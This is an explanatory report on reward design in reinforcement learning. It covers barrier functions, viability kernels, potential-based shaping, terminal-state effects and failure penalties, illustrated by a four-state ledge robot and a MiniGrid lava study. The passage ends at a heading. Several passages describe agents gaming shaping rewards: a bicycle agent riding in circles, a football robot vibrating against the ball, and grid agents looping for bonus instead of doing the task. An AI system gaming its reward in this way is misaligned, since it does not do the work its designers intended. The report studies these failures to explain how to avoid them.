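# Rewards that encode invariants instead of goals, and what they preserve

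## Goals, invariants and certificates

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that gets more reward. Most rewards describe a goal, for example by giving points for reaching a door or for every metre walked, but some describe a property. An engineer who wants a robot never to leave a safe part of the floor can add a term that increases the reward for staying inside it or reduces the reward for leaving. The term is meant to make "the robot is in the safe part" an invariant, which is a property that, once true of the system, stays true at every later step. Reward terms of this kind have no settled name. In this report, a certificate reward is any term meant to enforce or certify an invariant rather than describe a task, and the task reward is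 whatever described the task before anyone added that term.

The agent maximises the sum of the task reward and the safety term, which can cause two problems. The behaviour that was best for the task may no longer maximise the total, or unsafe behaviour may still maximise it because it earns so much task reward. Which of these happens depends on the exact form of the safety term, and for several common forms there are theorems that settle it.

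### Rewards, policies and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward r for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives, for each state, either an action to take or a probability for each action.

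The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The number γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024, *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*). At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A reward of c at every step, forever, has a discounted total of c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9.

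The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the return to expect from starting there and following that policy. The optimal value function V gives the best return that any policy can achieve. When each action leads to one definite next state, it satisfies

V(s) = the maximum, over actions, of r + γV(s').

An optimal policy picks a maximising action in every state. Several policies can be optimal for the same reward, so a careful analysis of a reward change considers its effect on the whole set of optimal policies.

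### Reaching and staying

Goals and invariants differ in logical form, and computer scientists separated them long before reinforcement learning researchers took an interest. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, wrote that showing a program is correct requires proving two essentially different types of property: safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In a later retrospective, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. For a robot, "eventually reach the door" is a liveness property and "always stay on the floor" is a safety property.

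An example from the 1977 paper shows how to prove that a property always holds. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, while another takes messages out. The goal is to prove that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport attached an assertion to each point in the two programs, then checked that the assertions hold at the start and that any single step from a state where they hold leads to another state where they hold. These checks suffice however long the programs run, and they avoid the infeasible task of listing every possible interleaving of the two processes. The assertions were more detailed than 0 ≤ n ≤ b because they also related n to the counters that the processes use. One often has to prove a stronger property than the one wanted, because some steps may not preserve the weaker property on its own.

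In reinforcement learning, the same contrast is between "there is" and "for all". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a reachability specification as the set of runs in which the target condition holds at some step, and a safety specification as the set of runs in which the safe condition holds at every step. A policy's score is the probability that its run belongs to the set.

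That score can differ greatly from a discounted return. A policy that fails with probability 0.001 at every step will almost surely fail eventually, so its probability of staying safe for ever is 0, compared with 1 for a policy that never fails. But with a reward of 1 for each safe step and γ = 0.9, the policy that never fails has a return of 10 and the other has a return of about 9.9, so a modest task bonus for the failing policy would reverse their order. Alur and colleagues prove that when the transition probabilities are unknown, no robust reduction turns safety or reachability specifications into discounted rewards, where "robust" means that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the specification. They also prove that no learning algorithm for safety specifications can guarantee a limit, set in advance from the size of the problem and the required precision,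 on how often it will output a policy that is not close to the best. A reward that captures "always" therefore needs something beyond the general theory, such as knowledge of the dynamics or a special structure in the problem.

The word "invariant" has a second use in this field. Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) studied which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Policy invariance in this sense means that the old and new rewards have the same set of optimal policies. It doesn't mean that the system stays within some set of states. A reward can have one kind of invariance without the other, and in the ledge example below, it cannot have both.

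### States where failure is already certain

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as "the car has hit the wall". *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains why safety requires more than choosing, at every step, an action whose next state lies outside this set. That rule can become impossible to follow, because the system can reach an unviable state, in which it is still intact but every possible course of action ends in failure.

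Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the maximum braking rate, which comes to 90 metres. If a wall is 60 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is already unviable because it will hit the wall in about two and a half seconds even under full braking. On ice, b is smaller, so the unviable states begin further from the wall.

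The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. For the car, it is every combination of distance and speed with distance at least v²/(2b). A policy that avoids failure for ever from one state also avoids it for ever from the next state it visits, so every state in the kernel has an action that keeps the system in the kernel. A policy that always chooses such actions makes the kernel an invariant region. No larger region can be kept free of failure because, as Massiani and colleagues note, a system that leaves the kernel fails within finite time. They call the kernel the largest safe set, and define a safe policy as one that avoids the failure set for ever from every starting state in the kernel.

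An agent can stay inside some smaller regions of the kernel but not others. For example, a car exactly 100 metres from the wall at 30 metres per second is in a viable state, but no driver can keep it there.

### Certificates and barrier functions

Computing the kernel directly requires reasoning about all futures. A certificate avoids this because it is a function of the state whose values, checked one step at a time, prove that a property holds for all time. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) names Lyapunov functions and barrier functions as the two most common kinds. A Lyapunov function certifies stability. It is positive away from a target point and keeps falling, so the system approaches the target. A barrier function certifies that the system stays within its constraints. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan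 and colleagues, 2019) relates these to the older distinction between liveness and safety, with stability as an example of liveness and invariance as an example of safety.

The version for systems that move in discrete steps is the useful one for reinforcement learning. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, state it with two conditions. Fix a rate α greater than 0 and at most 1. A function h of the state is a barrier function if

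1. h(s) < 0 for every state s in the failure set;
2. for every state s with h(s) ≥ 0, some action leads to a next state s' with h(s') ≥ (1 − α)h(s).

The certified region is the set of states where h is at least zero. Condition 1 keeps the failure set out of it. Condition 2 says that the agent always has a move that does not lose too much h. If the agent makes such a move every time, safety for all time follows in three lines:

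- h(s₀) ≥ 0, because the system starts in the region.
- h(s₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(s₀) ≥ 0, because 1 − α is not negative.
- h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗh(s₀) ≥ 0 for every t, by repeating the same step, and so no sₜ is in the failure set.

This is a quantitative version of Lamport's pair of checks. In *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) prove invariance by the same induction for a more general rate that may vary with h.

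Condition 2 rules out functions that are non-negative in states where failure is already unavoidable. Distance to the wall is one such function. It meets condition 1 because it is negative only beyond the wall. But at 60 metres and 30 metres per second its value is 60, although even full braking cannot keep it from becoming negative a few moments later. It therefore fails condition 2 and certifies nothing. Distance minus stopping distance meets both conditions. Its value in the same state is −30, and from any state where it is non-negative, full braking holds it constant until the car stops. In general, the certified region of a valid barrier function always lies inside the viability kernel, because the three lines above would otherwise prove an unviable state safe. The region need not fill the kernel, and Massiani and colleagues remark that engineers typically use a barrier function to keep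 the system within a conservative part of it.

The rate α sets how fast the system may approach the edge. At α = 1 the condition is just h(s') ≥ 0, so anything inside the region is allowed. At α = 0.1 each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining h. Smaller values keep the system further from the boundary, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts it. (That paper writes γ for the rate. It is not the discount factor.)

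Allowing h to fall is fairly recent. Ames and colleagues trace the subject to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a region is invariant in continuous time exactly when h is not decreasing at any point of its boundary. Viability theory extended the idea to controlled systems. In the 2000s, researchers verifying systems with both digital and physical parts developed barrier certificates, and early versions for controlled systems required that h never fall anywhere in the region. This is safe but too strict, since it would prevent a car from ever driving towards a wall, however distant. The modern condition lets h fall, but limits how fast it can do so more tightly as it nears zero. In *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, Agrawal and Sreenath (2017) extended this condition to discrete time and applied it to a two-legged robot walking among moving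 obstacles. Checking only the boundary is not enough in discrete time, because a system that moves in steps can go from well inside the region to well outside without touching the boundary.

Kushwaha and Biron list several ways to use a barrier function in a learning system, including rewards, training losses, constraints, safety filters and verification tools. A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one before it takes effect. Guerrier and colleagues class methods that manipulate rewards as soft constraints, which encourage safe behaviour without an explicit guarantee, and filters as hard constraints, which intervene on the action itself. The three-line proof begins with "if the agent makes such a move every time". A filter enforces this condition, provided its model of the system is right. A reward only gives the agent an incentive to make such moves, and the agent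 will still make a different move if something else in the sum outweighs that incentive.

### The ledge example

This can happen in a problem with only four states. A robot stands at the wall, in the middle or on the ledge. At each step it can stay where it is or move one place. Staying or moving gives a reward of 0.2 from the wall, 0.5 from the middle and 1 from the ledge. From the ledge the robot can also jump, which gives a reward of 12 and puts it in the failure state, where it remains and receives no further reward. Every action is deterministic, and γ = 0.9.

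Staying on the ledge forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and jumping is worth 12. Delaying the jump does not help, because one more step on the ledge followed by a jump is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. So the optimal policy for the task reward is to walk to the ledge and jump at once, while the best safe policy is to walk to the ledge and stay there.

| State | h | Value of staying put for ever | Best value, any policy | Best value, safe policies |
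| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | 2 | 2 | 10.37 | 8.75 |
| Middle | 1 | 5 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Ledge | 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Failure | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The jump is obviously unsafe, but whether the optimal policy makes it depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, staying on the ledge would be worth 20, and the optimal policy would be safe even without a safety term. The optimal policy switches from jumping to staying at γ = 11/12, or about 0.917. A designer who happened to choose 0.95 might never learn that the task reward had this flaw.

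The viability kernel consists of the wall, the middle and the ledge, since the robot can stay put in any of them. This example is easier than the car example because there are no unviable states, so the robot can always stop at the last moment.

The function h in the table is a barrier function for any rate α, because it is negative at failure and staying put always satisfies the second condition. The rate affects which moves satisfy that condition. Walking from the wall to the middle takes h from 2 to 1, which requires α of at least 0.5. Walking from the middle to the ledge takes h from 1 to 0, which requires α = 1. Jumping takes h from 0 to −1, which violates the condition at every rate. With α = 0.5, a robot that starts at the wall and satisfies the condition can get no further than the middle and can earn at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. The best safe policy earns 8.75 from the same place.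 Satisfying this barrier condition is sufficient for safety, but at rates below 1 it can rule out safe policies that earn much more reward.

The move from the middle to the ledge also exposes a gap in the theory. Ahmadi and colleagues, whose definition in effect keeps the rate below 1, state that a region is invariant if and only if a barrier function for it exists. They argue the "only if" half by constructing a rate for the given h. But the robot that walks to the ledge and stays there never leaves the three safe places, and for this h no rate below 1 fits its path. Letting α equal 1, as Tan and colleagues do, closes the gap. Adding 1 to h at each of the three safe places also works, and α = 0.5 is then enough for the whole walk. At α = 0.5, the original and modified functions certify the same region but permit different behaviour inside it.

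### Three things a certificate reward might preserve

Suppose an engineer adds a safety term to the ledge robot's reward, and the robot then learns a policy that is optimal for the new total reward. "The term does no harm" could mean at least three things, and all three may be false for a given term.

It could mean that the term preserves all the optimal policies of the task reward. This property is called policy invariance, and one well-known family of terms, built from differences of a function of the state, has it in every problem. Policy invariance is undesirable on the ledge because the only optimal policy ends in a jump, and a term that preserves the set of optimal policies preserves the jump. Whenever every optimal policy for the task is unsafe, no term can provide both policy invariance and safety, however much it resembles a certificate.

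Most engineers probably want the best of the safe policies instead. Massiani and colleagues write this as a constrained problem, maximising the return over safe policies only. For the robot, the solution is to walk to the ledge and stay there, which gives a return of 8.75 starting from the wall. A reward term that preserves this policy has to make jumping unattractive without changing the ranking of the policies that never jump, so that standing on the ledge remains better than standing in the middle.

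The term may preserve only the safe region, which is the weakest possibility. Every policy that is optimal for the new total then keeps the robot among the wall, the middle and the ledge, but there is no guarantee about what it does there. A robot that stands at the wall forever satisfies this condition, even though it earns 2 and a safe robot could have earned 8.75.

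## Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

The reward terms that never change the set of optimal policies came from research on making agents learn faster and had little to do with safety. If an agent is rewarded only at the end of a long task, it may take a very long time to reach that reward by chance. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. The name comes from experimental psychology, where B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it.

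An agent can learn to collect the added rewards instead of doing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. In *Shaping*, a university lecture, Parr (2024) describes a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball, which "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's problem on a 20-by-20 grid by giving an agent a reward of 1 for every step right or down, the two directions that lead to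 the goal. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at its task, because it found a loop that gave more reward than reaching the goal.

A simple numerical example illustrates *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent moves along a row of states, receiving −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. A designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step right and a step back now give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects an unlimited total. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for every step to the left, which makes the total for the same two steps −2. One way to do this is to give each state a number, here 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and add the change in that number to the reward for each step. The shaping rewards then sum to zero over any route that returns to its starting point.

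### The theorem and its proof

With discounting, the term that does this job is

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Here Φ, the potential, is a bounded function of the state, and γ is the agent's own discount factor. Adding F to the task reward is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a policy is optimal with F if and only if it is optimal without it, whatever the transition probabilities are.

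The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the path never stops, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This holds for every path, so it also holds for the average over random paths. Each policy's value at a state s therefore shifts by −Φ(s). The agent does not choose where it starts, so the shift is the same for all policies and cannot change which of them is best.

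The shaping term shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies and not just the best one, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that was within 0.1 of the best return still is. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare the shaping term to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two places does not depend on the route.

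### Why the ledge robot still jumps

In the ledge example, using the barrier function h as the potential Φ leaves the robot's best policy unchanged, even though it penalizes the robot for approaching the edge and rewards it for retreating. Here h is 2 at the wall, 1 in the middle and 0 on the ledge, so moving from the middle to the ledge adds a reward of −1, and moving back adds 0.9. If the potential is also 0 at failure, staying on the ledge forever is still worth 10 and jumping is still worth 12. From the middle, the value of walking to the ledge and jumping falls from 11.3 to 10.3, but the value of staying there also falls by 1, from 5 to 4. The robot therefore still walks to the ledge and jumps.

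Making the potential larger doesn't help. With Φ = 1000(h + 1), which is also 0 at failure, the jump gives 12 − 1000 = −988. An engineer who reads this number in a log might conclude that the reward punishes jumping severely. However, each step of standing on the ledge now gives 1 + 900 − 1000 = −99, which adds up to −990 after discounting over an endless stay, so jumping is still better by 2.

For any potential and any task, a policy-invariant term likewise can't impose an invariant that the task's optimal policy violates. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes that "established theory guarantees safety for fixed shaping signals". "Safety" here means that shaping preserves the original objective, whose optimal policy violates the invariant in the ledge example.

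Potential-based shaping is still useful to a designer who enforces safety by other means. Suppose a safety filter turns every attempted jump into a step on the spot. The theorem holds for any transitions, so it still applies after the filter changes them. The best policy is then to walk to the ledge and stay, and the designer can add any potential that speeds up learning without changing that policy.

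### Other terms and the environments that defeat them

The 1999 theorem has a converse. If a shaping term cannot be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any function Φ, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original one. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates both halves of the theorem in this form. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives a three-state construction modelled on the original proof.

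From state A, the agent can go straight to an end state C, or it can go to B and then to C. Rewards stop at C. Let Δ be the extra shaping reward, after discounting, that the detour earns over the direct route. A potential term makes Δ zero, since both routes start at A and end at C. Suppose a different term makes Δ positive, and the only task reward is Δ/2 for the direct step. The direct route is then best for the task, but the shaped agent takes the detour because its extra shaping reward is larger than the task reward it gives up. If Δ is negative, a task reward of −Δ/2 for the step from A to B, and none elsewhere, makes the shaped agent wrongly take the direct route. Lu and colleagues use this construction for games with several players, where potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

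The converse establishes only that a term outside the potential family changes the optimal policy in some environment, so the term may be harmless in the problem at hand. For example, subtracting 1 from the ledge robot's reward for jumping leaves jumping worth 11 against 10 for staying, so the optimal policy is unchanged. No potential produces this term, because it lowers the return from jumping but not from staying. If standing on the ledge earned 1.15 per step, or 11.5 in total, jumping would still be best under the task reward, at 12, but the same penalty would make staying optimal. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* accordingly notes that other terms may give suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

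Jenner and colleagues proved that even when a designer can rule out some transitions, potential terms are still the only additive terms that are sure to preserve the optimum. Their proof assumes that wherever two different next states are possible, there are different actions that could lead to them, as there are on the ledge. To be sure that any other term preserves the optimum, the designer also needs information about the task reward. This matters for safety because a term that corrects an unsafe optimum can't be a potential term, and whether it is strong enough depends on the numbers in the task. On the ledge, a penalty for failure has to be larger than 2.

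For a single problem whose transitions and discount factor are known, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward change that preserves the set of optimal policies. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old reward R₁ exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

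the expected value of R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') is at most Ψ(s),

with equality if and only if a is an optimal action under R₁. The function Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. The condition lets a designer choose the new values freely, provided that the old optimal actions attain them and all other actions fall short. Potential-based shaping is the case where Ψ is the old optimal value minus Φ. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also qualifies. So does the penalty of 1 on the ledge: Ψ is 11 there, which jumping attains, while one more step on the ledge comes to 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9. A penalty of 3 does not qualify, and it is the one that keeps the robot from jumping.

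The catalogue also includes changes that resemble safety terms but have no effect. Suppose an action leads to the middle or to the failure state with equal probability. Adding 5 to the reward for reaching the middle and subtracting 5 from the reward for failing leaves the action's expected reward unchanged, so it changes no policy's value. If the probability of failure later drops to 0.1, the same changes add 4 to the action's expected reward and make it more attractive. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards can be equivalent under one set of transitions yet differ arbitrarily for any action whose outcome probabilities change. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness, because its proof doesn't depend on the probabilities.

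### Where the episode ends

The telescoping proof assumed an infinite path, but most training runs consist of episodes that end. If an episode ends after N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The term −Φ(s₀) is still harmless, but γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent's actions affect both.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small counterexample. An agent can end the episode by entering one of two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with potential 0, so the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the goal with no reward. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but this does not solve the problem,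 because the same imbalance can arise from the potentials of the states just before the goals. Setting the potential to zero at whichever state ends the episode does solve it, because the final step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated.

The 1999 theorem is correct in its own setting. When γ is below 1, its definition applies the shaping term to every transition, including those from an end state back to itself. Training software usually stops the episode when the agent reaches an end state and leaves those transitions out, which in the ledge example determines whether the robot jumps.

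Suppose Φ still equals h at the three safe places, but the potential at failure is −3. The jump then receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) − 0 = −2.7, which lowers its value from 12 to 9.3. If the episode ends there, staying on the ledge is better and the robot is safe. If the robot instead stays in the failure state forever and the shaping continues, each step there gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. The discounted total of these rewards is 3 on arrival, or 2.7 at the moment of the jump. This cancels the 2.7 penalty, so the value of jumping returns to 12.

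| Potential at wall, middle, ledge, failure | After the jump | Value of jumping from the ledge | Value of staying on the ledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shaping | Episode ends | 12 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | Episode ends | 12 | 10 |
| 3000, 2000, 1000, 0 | Episode ends | −988 | −990 |
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | Episode ends | 11.1 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 0, −3 | Episode ends | 9.3 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 0, −3 | Shaping continues for ever | 12 | 10 |

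A potential of −c at a terminal failure state subtracts γc from the return of an agent that fails on its next step. This is a failure penalty, with the usual strengths and weaknesses, and it has to be big enough to work. The row with −1 at failure shows what happens when a designer puts the barrier function straight into the shaping formula without treating the end state separately. The penalty is then 0.9, and the robot still jumps. At −3 the robot is safe, but because of the penalty rather than the potential-based form. When someone reports that potential-based shaping made an agent avoid failures that its task rewarded, the first thing to check is the value of the potential at the terminal states.

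Adding a constant to every reward can have the same effect. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), so it can change the optimal policy when episodes end. On the ledge, a bonus of 0.3 per step corresponds to a potential of −3 everywhere, including at failure. Staying for ever is now worth 13, while jumping is worth 12.3 because the robot collects the bonus only once before the episode stops. The margin of 0.7 is the same as the margin between 10 and 9.3, because both changes leave a potential of −3 at the end of the episode.

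Time limits raise a similar question, since they stop an episode in a state that isn't terminal. Grześ, followed by Müller and Kudenko, sets the potential to zero in that state too. Leaving the potential unchanged instead introduces a small error. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the error is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows exactly what it does change in Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking each action a in each state s. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s', ·), which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state s', discounted by γ.

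Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts from some table Q₀. The other receives only the task reward but starts from Q₀ + Φ, with Φ(s) added to every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections at every step. For example, suppose the ledge robot walks from the middle to the ledge, with Φ = h and Q₀ = 0. The shaped learner receives a reward of 0.5 − 1 and its estimates are all 0, so its error is −0.5. The other learner starts with estimates of 1 in the middle and 0 on the ledge and receives a reward of 0.5, so its error is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, as nearly all rules in use do, therefore behaves identically for both.

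So a potential works like a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overrides it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* suggests speeding up learning by making the potential as close as possible to the task's optimal value function, because the values that remain to be learned are then all close to zero. If the potential equaled that function exactly, every step of the robot's walk to the ledge, and the jump itself, would have a total reward of 0, and every other action would have a negative one. The robot would then need less experience to learn to jump.

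Even an ideal potential can fail to help if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid task and varied only the initial Q-values. With initial values of 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent whose estimates start too high has to try every action before it can tell which is best, while one whose estimates start too low settles on whichever action it tried first. An initial value of 0.01, slightly above the zero that every optimal action earns, worked best in their comparison.

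A potential can also delay accidents. With Φ = 1000(h + 1), the ledge robot behaves as though every action on the ledge had a starting estimate of 1000. The first jump lowers the estimate for jumping, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate will avoid jumping while its other estimates are still inflated. Those estimates fall as it gains experience, and once they are accurate it jumps again. Anyone who tested the robot early in training would wrongly conclude that it was learning not to jump.

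Designers often want to revise a potential during training. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the potential of each state is the one that applied when the agent arrived there. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t), where t and t' are the times the agent arrived at s and s'. The sum still telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀). The potential need not converge, and Devlin and Kudenko tested random potentials that never did. However, Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because a table filled in at the start can't include later changes to the potential.

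A potential that also depends on the action is riskier. The sum then leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which differs between actions, so the learner has to correct for the potential before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues used such potentials, learned during training, to turn any bonus into a potential-based one, and their method stopped the looping on the 20-by-20 grid. They presented it as policy-invariant, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy, and proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero by the end of training instead. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) allows potentials that depend on any variables, provided that the terms left at the boundaries of the sum meet a condition.

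### Deaths during training

None of these theorems limits what an agent does before it has found the optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured what can happen during learning. They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. In each, an agent must cross a 9-by-9 grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner within 324 steps. A barrier with a single opening blocks the way. The barrier is wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no task reward. The layout changes every episode, and the agent sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 patch of the grid.

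The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Only the training reward varied between conditions, and each condition had 10 runs of 3 million steps, for a total of 160 runs. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were scaled to be −1 at the start, and both were set to 0 at the goal and in lava, as policy invariance requires. For comparison, a naive bonus rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away.

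When the potential is negative elsewhere, the rule for terminal states gives the agent a positive shaping reward for stepping into lava, because the step takes it from a negative potential to zero. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. This doesn't change how policies rank over a whole episode, because episodes that end in lava and at the goal collect the same discounted shaping total and differ only in task reward. But PPO learns from single rewards and short sums of them, so the paper predicted more deaths early in training.

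| Training reward, lava task | Early death rate, 7×7 view | Early death rate, 5×5 view | Final success, 7×7 view | Final success, 5×5 view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 0.225 | 0.187 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.430 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.582 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Straight-line potential, lowered beside lava | 0.563 | not run | 0.64 | not run |
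| Naive bonus | 0.077 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

The early death rate is the share of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava. The straight-line potential more than doubled this rate with the wide view and tripled it with the narrow one. This comparison was not preregistered, but the gap is large, at 0.39 with the narrow view (95% interval 0.30 to 0.48). The terminal rule is probably not the whole cause, because it applies to both potentials and the shortest-path potential raised deaths only slightly with the wide view. The straight-line potential also rewards the agent for heading directly at the lava between it and the goal.

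The shortest-path potential sped up learning in the lava task with both views, so shaping can be worth using there. The potential was less reliable in the wall task. With the narrow view, 3 of its 10 runs fell into loops and never learned, while all 10 runs with the task reward alone learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward, (γ − 1)Φ per step, that the agent gets for standing still when the potential is negative. They raised the potential by 1 to make that reward negative, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

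None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns a discounted total of about 2, while the task reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. When the trained agents took the action they rated highest, they looped in almost every episode, as the bicycle did. They also had the lowest early death rate in the lava task, at 0.077. An agent that never attempts the crossing has little reason to go near the lava, so a low death rate alone is poor evidence that a reward has taught an agent to do its task safely.

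The study came closest to a certificate with a potential meant to warn the agent about lava. This was the straight-line potential lowered by about 0.12 on every square next to lava, so that the agent would be penalized for approaching it. Deaths did not fall (0.563 against 0.533), and learning was no faster. The terminal rule may explain this. The agent loses about 0.12 when it steps onto a square beside the lava, but because the lava itself has potential 0, the agent gets about 0.12 more than before if it then steps into the lava.

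## Penalties for failure and the best safe policy

The simplest way to stop the ledge robot from jumping is to subtract a fixed amount p from its reward when it enters the failure state. Unlike a potential, this penalty can change which policy is best. For any p above 2, the robot walks to the ledge and stays there, which is the best of its safe policies. Starting from the wall, it earns 8.75 regardless of how far p is above 2.

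Engineers usually choose p by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues proved that the ledge example is typical of a large class of problems. For every penalty above a finite threshold p*, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and are also the best safe policies for the task. They call the value function of such a problem a safe value function. The penalty has no upper limit, so an engineer who doesn't know p* can in theory choose a very large one.

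The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that each action has one definite result, and that an unviable system always fails within some fixed time T_f. If the car from the first section has a top speed of 30 metres per second, T_f is 6 seconds, because an unavoidable crash takes longest when the car brakes fully from top speed slightly too late and reaches the wall almost at rest.

The time limit is hard to satisfy in smooth mathematical models. In a model of a balanced pencil, the closer the pencil starts to upright, the longer it takes to fall, with no maximum. Massiani and colleagues argue that real systems usually don't have this problem, even when their models do. For example, honeybees slow down before landing in a way that would take forever in a mathematical model, but they land because their legs reach the surface first.

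### Why a finite penalty is enough

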